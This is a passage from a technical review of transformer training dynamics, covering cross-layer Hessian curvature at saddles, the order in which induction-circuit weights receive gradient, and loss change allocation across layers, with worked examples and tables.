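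The cross entry between b and c is −a + 2a²bc, which equals −a when b and c are zero. Suppose the previous-token head develops for another reason, perhaps because it helps predict common three-token sequences. As a rises from 0 to 1, the cross entry falls from 0 to −1, even though b and c are still zero. A change in the first layer has therefore produced new curvature in the second.

The choice of parameter block also matters. Since b and c belong to the same head, measuring that head as one block gives eigenvalues of 1 and −1, while measuring its QK and VO weights separately gives zero for both. If the induction head had learned to copy first, so that c = 1, the missing parts would be a and b, which are in different layers. Only a cross-layer block would then show the direction in which the loss falls. Which case applies to a real circuit depends on the order in which its parts form.

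Real weights start small rather than at exactly zero. If all three weights have the same value, the Hessian changes as follows while they grow:

| Value of each weight | Loss | Each diagonal entry | Each cross entry | Lowest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.00000001 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.0001 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.06 | −0.38 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

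When the weights reach 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 0.2%, but the cross entries are already about a thousand times larger than the diagonal ones. The diagonal entries are largest when the circuit is complete, so in this example curvature measured one layer at a time would peak after the transition, while the negative curvature between layers would be detectable beforehand.

### How long the flat stretch lasts

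The number of small weights also determines how long training stays near the saddle. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, start with a chain of single weights in which r weights begin at a small value ε and the others stay near 1. Each small weight w then grows at a rate proportional to w^(r−1). If the constant of proportionality is 1, their formula gives these times for the small weights to reach 0.1:

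| Number of small weights | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

With two small weights, the downward curvature is close to −1 from the start, so the weights grow exponentially. With three, the curvature starts at about −2ε and strengthens only as the weights grow, so they stay small for much longer and the eventual change looks more abrupt.

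Rawal and DeWeese prove the same dependence on ε for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and squared loss. The exponent depends on the number of layers that start small, not on the total depth. They also prove that the small layers strengthen roughly together until the escape, so the transition in such a network involves all of them and cannot be located in just one. The result applies less directly to language models, where gradients stay far from zero throughout training.

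### Layers that need each other and layers that overlap

A large cross-layer block doesn't always indicate a circuit. Suppose two heads in different layers write the same thing into the residual stream, so the output is a + b and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². Every entry of the Hessian is then 1. The cross entry is as large in absolute value as the one at the saddle, but either head could bring the loss to zero alone.

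Splitting the Hessian into its Gauss-Newton part and the remainder separates the two cases. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the Gauss-Newton block for layers i and j as the average over examples of

Jᵢᵀ C Jⱼ

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to layer i's weights, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. This block is large when the two layers move the output in similar ways. For the redundant heads, it accounts for the entire cross entry. At the saddle of the two-weight network it is zero, and the −1 comes from the remainder, because changing one weight alters the effect of the other.

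Hong and colleagues point out that in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the remainder is zero within each layer but can be nonzero between layers. The squared-gradient estimate can therefore be accurate for each layer of such a network and still leave out how the layers depend on each other.

One can also divide the size of a cross entry by the geometric mean of the two diagonal entries. For the Gauss-Newton part alone, this ratio cannot exceed 1, because that part has no negative curvature. A ratio above 1 therefore means that the remainder contributes and that the Hessian has negative curvature. The ratio is exactly 1 for the redundant heads. For the two-weight network at a = 2, b = 1, it is 3/√(1 × 4) = 1.5, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.85. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the ratio at 1.5. In a larger network, a ratio below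 1 does not rule out negative curvature.

### Is the Hessian nearly block-diagonal?

Many optimizers assume that neural-network Hessians are nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the entries outside the diagonal blocks are small. If this were true with one block per layer, measuring one layer at a time would miss little.

The idea goes back to experiments Ronan Collobert reported in 2004 on two-class classifiers with one hidden layer. The blocks coupling different hidden neurons were small with cross-entropy loss but not with squared loss. Collobert noted that under cross-entropy these blocks contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor shrinks as training pushes p towards 1, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

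Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise two objections in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. First, the same factor multiplies the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks, so their ratio stays the same as they shrink. Second, the pattern exists before training has changed p. They found it at random initialization, with both losses, in a network with eight hidden neurons and 100 classes.

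They attribute the pattern to the number of classes, C. At initialization, each class has a probability p of about 1/C. In the output layer under cross-entropy, the curvature for one class's weights contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 1/C, while the block coupling two classes contains the product of their probabilities, about 1/C². The ratio of coupling to curvature is therefore about 1/C. In the hidden layer, a neuron's own curvature sums the squares of C output weights, which are all positive. The block coupling two neurons sums C products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the ratio falls as 1/√C. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio for 100 classes is 1% in the output layer and 10% in the hidden layer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 0.002% in the output layer and 0.4% in the hidden layer.

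These rates apply to neurons within the same layer. The proof does not cover blocks that couple different layers, where experiments gave different results. With cross-entropy, Dong and colleagues found a striped pattern between the two layers at initialization, which faded only during training. Zhang extended the experiment to four layers and found stripes between adjacent layers and dense blocks between distant ones. Weights on a connected path multiply each other, so most pairs of weights in distant layers interact. These blocks also faded with training.

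Zhang argues that the size of the cross-layer blocks is proportional to the gap between the current loss and its minimum. That gap includes the loss from abilities the model has not yet learned, so cross-layer blocks could be small at the end of training and still matter when a transition begins. They also don't always vanish at a minimum. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the loss is zero, but the cross-layer block is 1, the same as each diagonal entry, because its Gauss-Newton part remains.

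Two further results suggest that cross-layer blocks matter little in practice. Zhang cites a 2025 comparison by Abreu and colleagues, in which an optimizer for language models performed almost as well with a separate Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer as with one for the whole model. Hong and colleagues tested curvature approximations used to estimate how individual training examples affect the predictions of small handwritten-digit classifiers. Most of the error came from simplifying the blocks of individual layers rather than from dropping the blocks between them. But both studies started from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains none of the cross-layer curvature at the saddle. Hong and colleagues also warn that the theoretical case for block-diagonal Hessians rests on networks with one hidden layer.

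### The measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Evidence from a full-sized language model comes from Chen, Luo and Liu (2026), in *CommuteProp*, a method for fine-tuning a model whose layers are divided between two computers. To avoid waiting, each group of layers updates its weights using signals from the other groups that are several steps old. The resulting error has an upper limit that grows with the curvature between groups, so Chen and colleagues measured the entries of the Hessian in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 28 layers:

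| Size of entries | Within groups | Between groups | Ratio as printed | Ratio from the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.0149 | 0.00772 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 99th percentile | 0.00609 | 0.000311 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.0000405 | 0.00000281 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Typical entries between groups are thus 14 to 20 times smaller than typical entries within groups, but the largest entries between groups are about half as large as the largest within them, while the paper's ratio suggests 39%. Each group also contains several layers (3, 22 and 3 in the default arrangement), so an interaction between layers 5 and 20 counts as within a group.

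Many small entries can add up to a large effect. A 1,000 × 1,000 block filled with 0.001 has a spectral norm of 1, meaning that it can map a vector of length 1 to another vector of length 1. The norm is this large because the entries all have the same sign, so their contributions add up. With random signs, it would be only about 0.06. Statistics on the size of individual entries are the same in both cases.

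Suppose two layers have 1,000 weights each, and each layer's block of the Hessian has 0.5 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every entry of the cross-layer block is −0.001, those entries are 500 times smaller than the diagonal ones, but the full Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The loss therefore curves downward in a direction that can't be found from either layer's block alone. A circuit could produce this pattern, because many weights in one head would have to change together with many weights in another.

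Chen and colleagues did not estimate the norm of the cross-group blocks because they consider this too computationally demanding at this scale. Their training results are indirect evidence that the interactions were weak during fine-tuning. With signals 16 steps old, accuracy on an emotion-classification task was 90.9%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. On a task of extracting relations from scientific text, however, the score fell from 72.9 to 67.2. Fine-tuning also uses low learning rates and starts from a model that already has its basic circuits.

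Rescaling the weights can also make a Hessian look almost diagonal. In the two-weight network, changing the weights from a = 2, b = 1 to a = 20, b = 0.1 raises the largest diagonal entry from 4 to 400 but leaves the cross-layer block at 3.

### Interactions in branching architectures

A transformer is not a simple chain, because signals branch and merge again. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, organize the Hessian for networks of this kind. They treat each component as a node in a graph and ask how small changes to the outputs of two nodes jointly affect the loss. If the two branches meet at a later node, there are two contributions:

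- The later node passes back the curvature of everything after it.
- The merge can add curvature of its own if one input changes the effect of the other.

Adding outputs together creates no interaction of the second kind. Heads in the same layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so they interact only through later computation. This agrees with Zhang's finding that in a transformer, the Hessian of the query and key weights divides into one block per head. The finding supports measuring heads in the same layer separately, but Zhang's plots do not include blocks between layers.

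Attention multiplies queries by keys and then applies a nonlinear softmax. Both steps can add a remainder to the query-key block, beyond its Gauss-Newton part. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measured that block in a model with one attention head and 785 weights, trained on an artificial regression task. The Gauss-Newton part was less than 2% of the full block's norm before, during and after training, so a Gauss-Newton estimate would have missed nearly all of the interaction between queries and keys. In a ReLU network of similar size, the remainder was zero up to rounding error. However, the attention model still had a large error after training, and with squared loss the remainder disappears when the fit is exact.

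Their experiments on ResNet-18, an image classifier, suggest that direct paths around layers preserve long-range interactions. At initialization, with ReLU, the blocks between the most distant measured points were about as large as the blocks at a single point. Without the direct paths, they were about 627 times smaller. The residual stream gives a transformer similar paths, but the study did not include a full transformer.

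All of these blocks describe changes to activations, not weights. In the two-weight network, the block between the two layers' outputs equals b, which is zero at the saddle a = b = 0, while the block between the two weights is −1. An analysis of activations alone would therefore miss the escape direction. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh withdrew their paper's claims of a new general theory in a correction, and they do not present changes in their measures as established signs of a phase transition.

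### Measuring the blocks while a circuit forms

None of these experiments tracked cross-layer blocks while an induction circuit formed. Dong and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer, Chen and colleagues used a language model that had finished pretraining, and Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used a single attention head, which cannot form the circuit.

Hessian-vector products would make the measurement possible in a small model. The method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors that are nonzero only in the previous-token head's VO weights, then keeps the entries of the result for a later head's QK weights. The sum of the squares of those entries, averaged over many random vectors, approximates the sum of the squared entries in the Hessian block that couples the two sets of weights. Each product gives a value for every later head, so heads that never join the circuit can serve as a baseline.

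A form of power iteration can find the block's norm. Each round multiplies, keeps only the later head's entries, rescales them, multiplies again, and keeps only the earlier head's entries. At the 22 seconds per product reported for a 32-billion-parameter model, 50 rounds of two products each would take about 37 minutes for one pair of heads, which is slow but feasible. Repeating the calculation with the Gauss-Newton matrix would help show whether the heads depend on each other or merely overlap.

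Even a clear result would identify a pair of heads but not which one changes first. The Hessian is symmetric, so the block from the first head to the second contains the same numbers as the block from the second to the first. The order in which the heads change depends on the gradients each one receives.

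## In what order do the weights of an induction circuit receive gradient?

Most theoretical models of an induction circuit learn from the output backwards. The matrix that writes the induction head's answer receives useful gradient first, then the weights that direct that head's attention, and last the weights that form the previous-token head. As in the two-weight network, each weight's gradient contains the other weights as factors, so it stays small until they have grown. However, in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked during training, the previous-token heads appeared before the induction heads.

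### A task with trigger tokens

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed step-by-step account in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated sequences of 256 characters in which most characters depend only on the one before, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. A few "trigger" characters are instead followed by the same character throughout a sequence, and this successor is redrawn for each new sequence. For example, "a" might always precede "k" in one sequence and "t" in the next, so a model can predict the successor only by finding an earlier "a". When the triggers also varied between sequences, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted 95% of these successors after their first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

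The researchers then simplified the two-layer model. It has one head per layer and no normalization. They froze the embeddings, the output layer, the first layer's VO weights and the second layer's value matrix at random values. They also fixed both query matrices to the identity, so that each layer's key matrix does the work of a QK pair. Three trainable matrices remain for the circuit:

| Matrix | What it has to learn |
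|---|---|
| Second-layer output matrix | To raise the score of whichever token the head attends to |
| Second-layer QK matrix | To attend to positions that carry a copy of the current token |
| First-layer QK matrix | To attend from each position to the one before |

A fourth trainable matrix, a linear feed-forward layer, can store the ordinary character pairs.

Freezing the embeddings makes the other matrices easier to interpret. Random vectors with 128 entries are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix that is a sum of products vuᵀ returns approximately v when given u, like a lookup table. One can therefore test each matrix by multiplying it by each u and counting how often the output matches the right v best.

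### What one gradient step teaches each matrix

Bietti and colleagues show that three gradient steps, one per matrix, can build the circuit. Their derivation assumes unlimited data, a single trigger, uniform character frequencies and a loss computed only at the trigger's second occurrence.

The first step trains the second-layer output matrix. Attention is still uniform, so this matrix receives the average of all tokens in the sequence. When the correct answer is "k", the sequence always contains a "k", and on average no other token is more common than usual. The gradient therefore teaches the matrix to raise the score of "k" when "k" is in the average, and likewise for every other token. The matrix has now learned to copy, but predictions remain close to chance because an average over the whole sequence does not show which token followed the trigger.

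The second step trains the second-layer QK matrix. This matrix had no useful gradient before the first step, because the output matrix treated all tokens alike, so moving attention between them could not improve the prediction. Once the output matrix can copy, attending more to the position that holds the answer raises the correct token's score.

The QK matrix can't yet use a previous-token head to identify the answer's position, because none has formed. Uniform attention in the first layer is a weak substitute. At position t, it writes the average of the first t tokens into the residual stream, so a trigger at position 49 makes up 1/50, or 2%, of what it writes at position 50, where the answer is. Averaged over all positions in a 100-token sequence, the trigger's share is only about 0.7%. Because the answer's position contains more of the trigger than a typical position does, the gradient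 increases the second layer's attention to positions that contain the trigger.

The third step trains the first-layer QK matrix. Its gradient contains the product of what the first two steps stored, so it was negligible until both had happened. By then, every position from the first trigger onwards contains some of the trigger, so the second layer attends to all of them, and the model tends to predict the trigger. Concentrating the trigger's identity at the answer's position would lower the loss. The answer always comes directly after the trigger, so gradient descent trains the first layer to attend from each position to the one before it.

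The model learns this last association more weakly at later positions. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out that the learned score at position t is inversely proportional to t, so if the trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere, the score at position 200 is about a tenth of the score at position 20. This happens because absolute position encoding requires a separate association for every position. With relative encoding, all positions train the same association, "one step back", and Wang and Sato prove that its strength does not depend on t.

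### Freezing one matrix at a time

The derivation imposes the order of the steps, so it shows that this order works but doesn't show that ordinary training follows it. To test whether it does, Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified model on successors alone, without the feed-forward layer, and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations.

The QK matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the correct associations even with both QK matrices frozen, though accuracy stayed poor. The evidence that the second-layer QK matrix learns before the first-layer one is weaker. The second-layer matrix learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first-layer matrix did with the second frozen, but training the two together worked better than training either alone. The first-layer matrix also learned positions before 64 much faster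 than later ones. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, and triggers usually first appear early in a sequence, which increases the difference.

When all matrices trained together on the full task, the model learned the ordinary character pairs first. The output matrix also improved quickly, but this had little effect on accuracy. The QK matrices took longer. The researchers suggest that rare triggers mainly slowed the output matrix, while triggers that varied between sequences mainly slowed the QK matrices.

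### Three numbers for one circuit

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train all the weights together and still find a fixed order. Their model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers and a linear output layer, and it stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.

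With vectors of length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16. If they all start at zero, the data have no preferred direction and each step uses the exact average gradient, the weights can move in only 19 directions, whatever the value of D. One number describes the position along each direction. In experiments only three of the 19 became large, and training these three alone gave almost the same loss curve:

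- α, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it. This is the previous-token head.
- β, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ, in the output layer, outputs the label that the second layer found.

Muşat and colleagues count a number as emerged once it passes 0.5. They prove that, with enough pairs, γ emerges first, after a time proportional to N, followed by β and then α, both after times proportional to N². The proof assumes that only these three numbers change and that the queried pair comes last.

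The number γ grows first because even uniform attention returns an average that contains the right label, and predicting that average is better than predicting zero. Its gradient is proportional to 1/N, the label's approximate share of the average. The gradient for β contains a second factor of about 1/N, because the untrained first layer passes on only a faint trace of each item. The gradient for α is tied to the gradient for β:

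gradient for α = gradient for β × β(2N − 2) / (e^α + 2N − 2)

While β is zero, α receives no gradient at all. Later the order reverses. For N = 16, their formulas give the following gradient sizes, with γ held at 1 after the first row to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Stage | Output, γ | Second-layer attention, β | First-layer attention, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 1, β = 0, α = 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
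| γ = 1, β = 1, α = 0.48 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| γ = 1, β = 2, α = 1.83 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The first layer's gradient overtakes the second layer's when β is just above 1. Ranking the two attention layers by gradient norm during the steep part of the transition would therefore put the first layer ahead, although it was the last to receive any gradient. The output gradient peaks twice, at the very start and during the transition, and is small in between.

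The result on timing does not carry over directly to language models. Doubling the number of pairs in this task should roughly quadruple the training time, but the formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that when the length of the texts doubles, induction heads appear after about a third fewer updates. This may be because a language model has a loss at every position, so a longer text also gives it more repeated sequences to learn from, whereas this task has a loss only at the end.

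### Output before attention in other models

Three studies from 2026 support the first part of the order, in which output weights grow before attention weights. None of them shows which attention layer comes first.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed attention-only transformers with several layers trained on natural text. They start from very small weights and keep only the largest term of each gradient. After s steps with learning rate η, the weights have these approximate sizes, apart from factors that depend on the text:

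| Weights | Size after s steps | First step at which they move |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη | 1 |
| Value matrices | s²η²/2 | 2 |
| QK matrices and position weights | s⁴η⁴/8 | 3 |

The middle column is accurate when s is large, and the last column comes from the exact expressions. The powers of s follow from the factors in each gradient. A value matrix's gradient includes the output matrix as a factor, which grows as s, so the value matrix grows as s². A QK gradient includes both the output and value matrices, whose product grows as s³, so QK weights grow as s⁴.

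The guarantee covers only about five steps for the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on simple children's stories with a learning rate of η = 0.005. In practice, the weights stayed close to their predicted directions for much longer. With a learning rate ten times higher, every weight matrix still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its prediction after 100 passes through the data, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. However, the predictions are the same for every layer and describe associations between words, such as "fish" and "pond", rather than an induction circuit.

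In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow start of attention to saddles. They studied a one-layer model trained on data from a simple random process with one very common token. While the weights are near zero, the embedding and output weights grow exponentially in a direction set by token frequencies, but the leading term of the QK gradient vanishes. Training then approaches a second saddle, where the embedding and output weights have almost stopped changing and the QK weights are still tiny. There the query and key matrices each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. The downward curvature lies entirely in the Hessian block that couples these two matrices, as at the saddle of the two-weight network.

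The growth rate at this saddle is also proportional to the fourth power of the size of the embedding and output weights, so halving that size makes the attention weights grow 16 times more slowly. In an experiment with four tokens, attention to the most common token rose mainly between steps 350 and 550. Chen and colleagues saw similar changes in attention in small models trained on Wikipedia text and children's stories. But a one-layer model cannot form an induction circuit, and it first learned to attend to frequent tokens.

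In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) ask whether the order is necessary. In their main task, a model with one attention head and a linear output must detect whether a string contains an unknown target symbol. They prove that taking one gradient step on attention and then fully training the output fails for at least one target, whatever the step size. Taking one step on the output, then one on attention, and then training the output further succeeds for every target.

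Han and Ghoshdastidar also tested a simplified version of the trigger task in which they fixed the first layer to attend to the previous token:

| Training plan | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 2% |
| Output only | 16% |
| One attention step, then output | 26% |
| One output step, then one attention step | 100% |
| Both together | 100% |

This strongly supports the output-first order for the induction head. It cannot show whether the previous-token head comes last, because that head was present from the start.

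One of their six tasks, detecting whether a string contained both of two symbols, was an exception. They used four heads, and training attention alone reached 94% accuracy, compared with 93% for the three-phase plan. They suggest that with several heads, some may by chance begin with output weights that favour a target, so the attention in those heads gets a useful gradient immediately. The order may therefore be less strict in large models, which have many heads and random starting weights.

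### The reverse order in a small language model

In Hoogland and colleagues' model, previous-token heads developed one stage before induction heads. This seems to reverse the last step of the theory, in which the second layer's attention trains the first layer's, but it doesn't contradict the claim that output weights come before attention weights.

Part of the conflict may come from how one decides that a head has formed. Researchers usually identify heads by their attention patterns, whereas Muşat and colleagues use the size of a weight, and at their threshold of 0.5 neither head does anything visible. The link between the two gradients also fixes the value of α for each value of β, which makes it possible to calculate both attention patterns along the same training path. For 16 pairs, with the first-layer figure taken at the last label, the results are:

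| β | α | First layer: attention on the preceding item | Second layer: attention on the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 3.47 | 52% | 13% |
| 4 | 4.63 | 77% | 42% |
| 5 | 5.37 | 88% | 72% |

The order in which the layers emerge in the same model depends on whether it is measured by weights or by attention patterns. The second layer emerges first by weight, but the previous-token head develops its attention pattern first, passing 50% while the induction head is still at 13%. The induction head lags because it can only match items that the first layer has passed on.

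In Hoogland and colleagues' model, too, the circuit's weights began to change well before its attention patterns did. But the criterion probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the calculation, β's gradient is about fifty times larger at β = 3 than at the start, so the second head forms almost immediately after the first. In the language model, however, the previous-token heads formed in their own stage, which lasted 2,000 steps.

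A second explanation is that previous-token heads have another use in real text. In the trigger task, the next character depends either on the current character alone or on a trigger's earlier successor, so information about the previous character doesn't lower the loss until the second layer can search for it. The same is true of the item-label task because its labels are random. In English, the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so a first-layer head can lower the loss by attending one step back, even without a second layer.

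Hoogland and colleagues' model learned common sequences of three and four tokens before its previous-token heads developed, which fits this explanation. The theory of Im and colleagues also fits, since in it natural text gives the position weights of every layer a gradient at the same early order. Neither result shows that such a gradient produced the heads. A direct test would be to train the same model on text in which the previous token adds no information and see whether the order reverses.

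If previous-token heads do form on their own, the equations of Muşat and colleagues predict the observed order. Suppose α has already reached 4 for some other reason, while β is still zero. The first layer then passes on 65% of the right item instead of 3%, and β's gradient is 20 times larger than it would be otherwise, so the second layer learns faster.

The simplified architecture is less likely to explain the difference. Bietti and colleagues repeated their experiment with trainable embeddings, layer normalization and a non-linear MLP, and the matrices learned their associations in a similar way. That version used the same artificial data, which suggests that the difference comes from the data. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token attention, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. In such a model, the gradient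 for the second layer's attention would also be divided among several heads, so measuring only one of them could understate it.

The optimizer may also affect the order. These theories use plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient moves slowly. Because AdamW scales each weight's step separately, a first-layer matrix with a tiny but consistent gradient could move about as fast as the output matrix. This follows from how AdamW works, but none of the experiments above tested whether it explains the reversed order.

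### What the gradient norms should show

Each account predicts an order in which the gradient norms of the blocks should rise above their early values:

| Account | Predicted order |
|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Second-layer output matrix, second-layer QK, first-layer QK |
| Muşat and colleagues | Output layer, second-layer QK, first-layer QK; the first layer then overtakes the second |
| Im and colleagues | Output layer, value matrices, QK weights, with all layers rising together |
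| Chen and colleagues | Embeddings and output layer, then query and key matrices together |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | Output weights, then attention weights |
| Previous-token heads with another use | Output weights, first-layer QK, second-layer QK, then perhaps a second rise in first-layer QK |

The last row is an inference from the second explanation. The second rise would come when the induction head starts to rely on the previous-token head and passes a new gradient back to it.

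The accounts differ most clearly before the second layer's QK weights have changed. If the circuit trains backwards from the output, the previous-token head's QK gradient should be no larger at that point than those of other first-layer heads, but if the head is useful on its own, its gradient should already be larger. The signal would be small and easily lost in batch noise, so the dot product of gradients from two independent batches would be a safer measure than the ordinary norm. With AdamW, one would also have to record how far each matrix moved, because the block with the largest gradient may not change the most.

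## Which layers and heads get the credit when the loss falls?

Loss change allocation combines a weight's gradient with its movement to estimate how much of each change in the loss came from that weight. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced the method for image classifiers. At every training step, they compute

credit of a weight = its gradient × its movement

The gradient here is of the loss over the whole training set, not just the current batch. A credit is negative if the movement lowered the loss and positive if it raised it. Credits have the same units as the loss, so one can add them over any number of steps and any group of weights, such as one head's query matrix.

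### Credit on two weights

Take the loss ½(1 − ab)² at a = 1 and b = 0.1, and make one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1:

| | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.09 | −0.9 | |
| Movement | 0.009 | 0.09 | |
| Credit | −0.00081 | −0.081 | −0.0818 |

The loss falls by 0.0783, from 0.4050 to 0.3267, so the total credit is about 4% larger than the actual fall. The second weight, b, gets 99% of the credit.

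A gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a block's movement lowered or raised the loss. It also doesn't depend on whether the block moved, whereas a frozen layer gets no credit however large its gradient. In this example, the credits give no information beyond the gradients, because each credit is −0.1 times the squared gradient. They add information only when the movement isn't a fixed multiple of the full-data gradient, as happens with batch noise, momentum or Adam. If both weights moved by 0.05, as in a simplified version of Adam, b's share of the credit would fall from 99% to 91%.

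### Accuracy and cost

Multiplying the starting gradient by the movement assumes that the gradient stays constant during the step. Lan and colleagues correct for this by averaging the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of the step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 (Simpson's rule). In the example, the corrected credits are −0.0011 for a and −0.0772 for b, which add up to the true change. If the error is still too large, they divide the step into smaller pieces.

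The correction matters much more in real networks. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained with SGD, the uncorrected credits overstated the total fall in the loss by about 1,190%, while the corrected ones were within 0.04% of it. The uncorrected credits overstated the fall in all nine setups that Lan and colleagues tested, by between 75% and 4,250%. The loss mostly curves upward along the path of training, so a step lowers it less than the slope at the start of the step implies. Without the correction, sharp blocks can therefore get too much credit compared with flat ones.

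Full-data gradients are slow to compute. ResNet-20 has only 273,000 weights, but the calculation took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU, or about 26 hours for 5,000 steps. Reusing the training batch would be faster but would bias the result, because the noise in that batch's gradient also influenced how the weights moved. With plain gradient descent and no correction, every weight would seem to lower the loss at every step.

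Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, used a fresh batch for each gradient instead. The noise in that gradient is unrelated to the parameters' movement, so it averages out, as it does in the dot product of gradients from two independent batches. On a set of 10,000 sentences, this method ranked the parts of a transformer in nearly the same order as the full-data method, with a rank correlation of 0.905. It only doubled the training time.

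### Layers that raised the loss

At a typical step, barely more than half of the weights that affect the loss lower it. Lan and colleagues measured 50.7% in ResNet-20 trained with SGD and at most 57.8% in any main setup. Weights in ResNet-20 reversed direction about every seven steps, so one weight's credit at a single step means little, and sums over whole layers are more informative.

In ten runs of ResNet-20 with SGD, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss on balance, while every other layer lowered it. The first layer typically lowered the loss for a few hundred steps before it began to raise it. One might expect training to improve if such a layer stayed at its random starting values, but this was true in only one of three cases:

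| Layer that raised the loss | Result of freezing it |
|---|---|
| First layer of ResNet-20 | No improvement, because other layers lowered the loss less |
| Last layer of ResNet-20 | Lower training and test loss |
| Last layer of AllCNN, another image classifier | Higher training loss |

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer of ResNet-20 was reacting too late to changes in the other layers. With momentum of 0.9, each update uses gradients that are nine steps old on average. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its total credit moved steadily from positive (raising the loss) to negative (lowering it), but neighbouring layers began to raise the loss. A layer's credit therefore depends on how quickly the other layers move, as well as on its own weights.

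The timing of credit may not distinguish layers either. In a three-layer digit classifier, of the 20 steps at which each layer lowered the loss most, 12 were shared by all three layers. These peaks lasted a single step, so layers could still differ over a transition that takes thousands of steps.

### Credit in transformers

Zhu and colleagues studied a translation transformer, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. The first and last encoder layers got the most credit within the encoder, and credit increased with depth in the decoder. The embeddings and the output matrix got little, but the researchers divided each group's credit by its number of weights, which lowers the score of a large embedding matrix full of rare words. Within the embeddings, frequent words got most of the credit. The researchers also used the uncorrected formula,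 so their rankings are more reliable than their values.

*A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions* (Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2022) compared 12-layer transformers trained for translation, next-token prediction and filling in masked words. The MLP matrices got much more credit than the attention matrices in all three. Part of this gap comes from size, because the study summed credit across weights and each MLP matrix had four times as many weights as an attention matrix. In the next-token model, MLP credit rose with depth, while attention credit was highest in layer 1 and layers 6 to 10.

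No whole layer raised the loss on balance in these models, unlike in ResNet-20. In the masked-word model, though, query and key matrices often raised it at individual steps. This happened 2,055 times for query matrices and 1,565 times for key matrices, compared with 24 for value matrices and 6 for output matrices. The next-token model had no such imbalance, and none of its matrices raised the loss after step 1,072. Only comparisons between components are meaningful, because the credits in the study's plots run into the millions, far more than the loss per token could fall.

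### Credit is not cause

The freezing experiments show that a layer's credit doesn't predict what would happen if the layer stopped learning. The two-weight example helps explain why. Although b gets 99% of the credit, its gradient is large only because a has already reached 1. If a were 0.1, b's credit for the same kind of step would be −0.00098, about 80 times smaller. If a were zero, b would get no credit.

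Adding up credits over the whole of training does not remove this problem. Suppose that both weights grow from 0 to 1 in tiny steps, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The order in which they grow determines how the credit is divided:

| Order of growth | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | −0.5 |
| b first, then a | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both together | −0.25 | −0.25 |

All three paths end with the same network, which needs both weights. The total credit is also the same, but the weight that moves last can get all of it.

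An induction circuit could produce the same pattern. If previous-token heads form first, as in the model of Hoogland and colleagues, and then stop changing, they would get no credit for the later bump in the loss curve, even if the bump could not have happened without them. Credit measures which movements lowered the loss at the time. Finding the cause requires changing a component and checking whether the transition still happens.

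The division of credit also depends on the directions along which we measure movement. If we describe the step in the first example by how far a and b move together and how far they move apart, instead of by each weight separately, the same total of −0.0818 splits 60% to 40% rather than 99% to 1%.

### Changes hidden in the total loss

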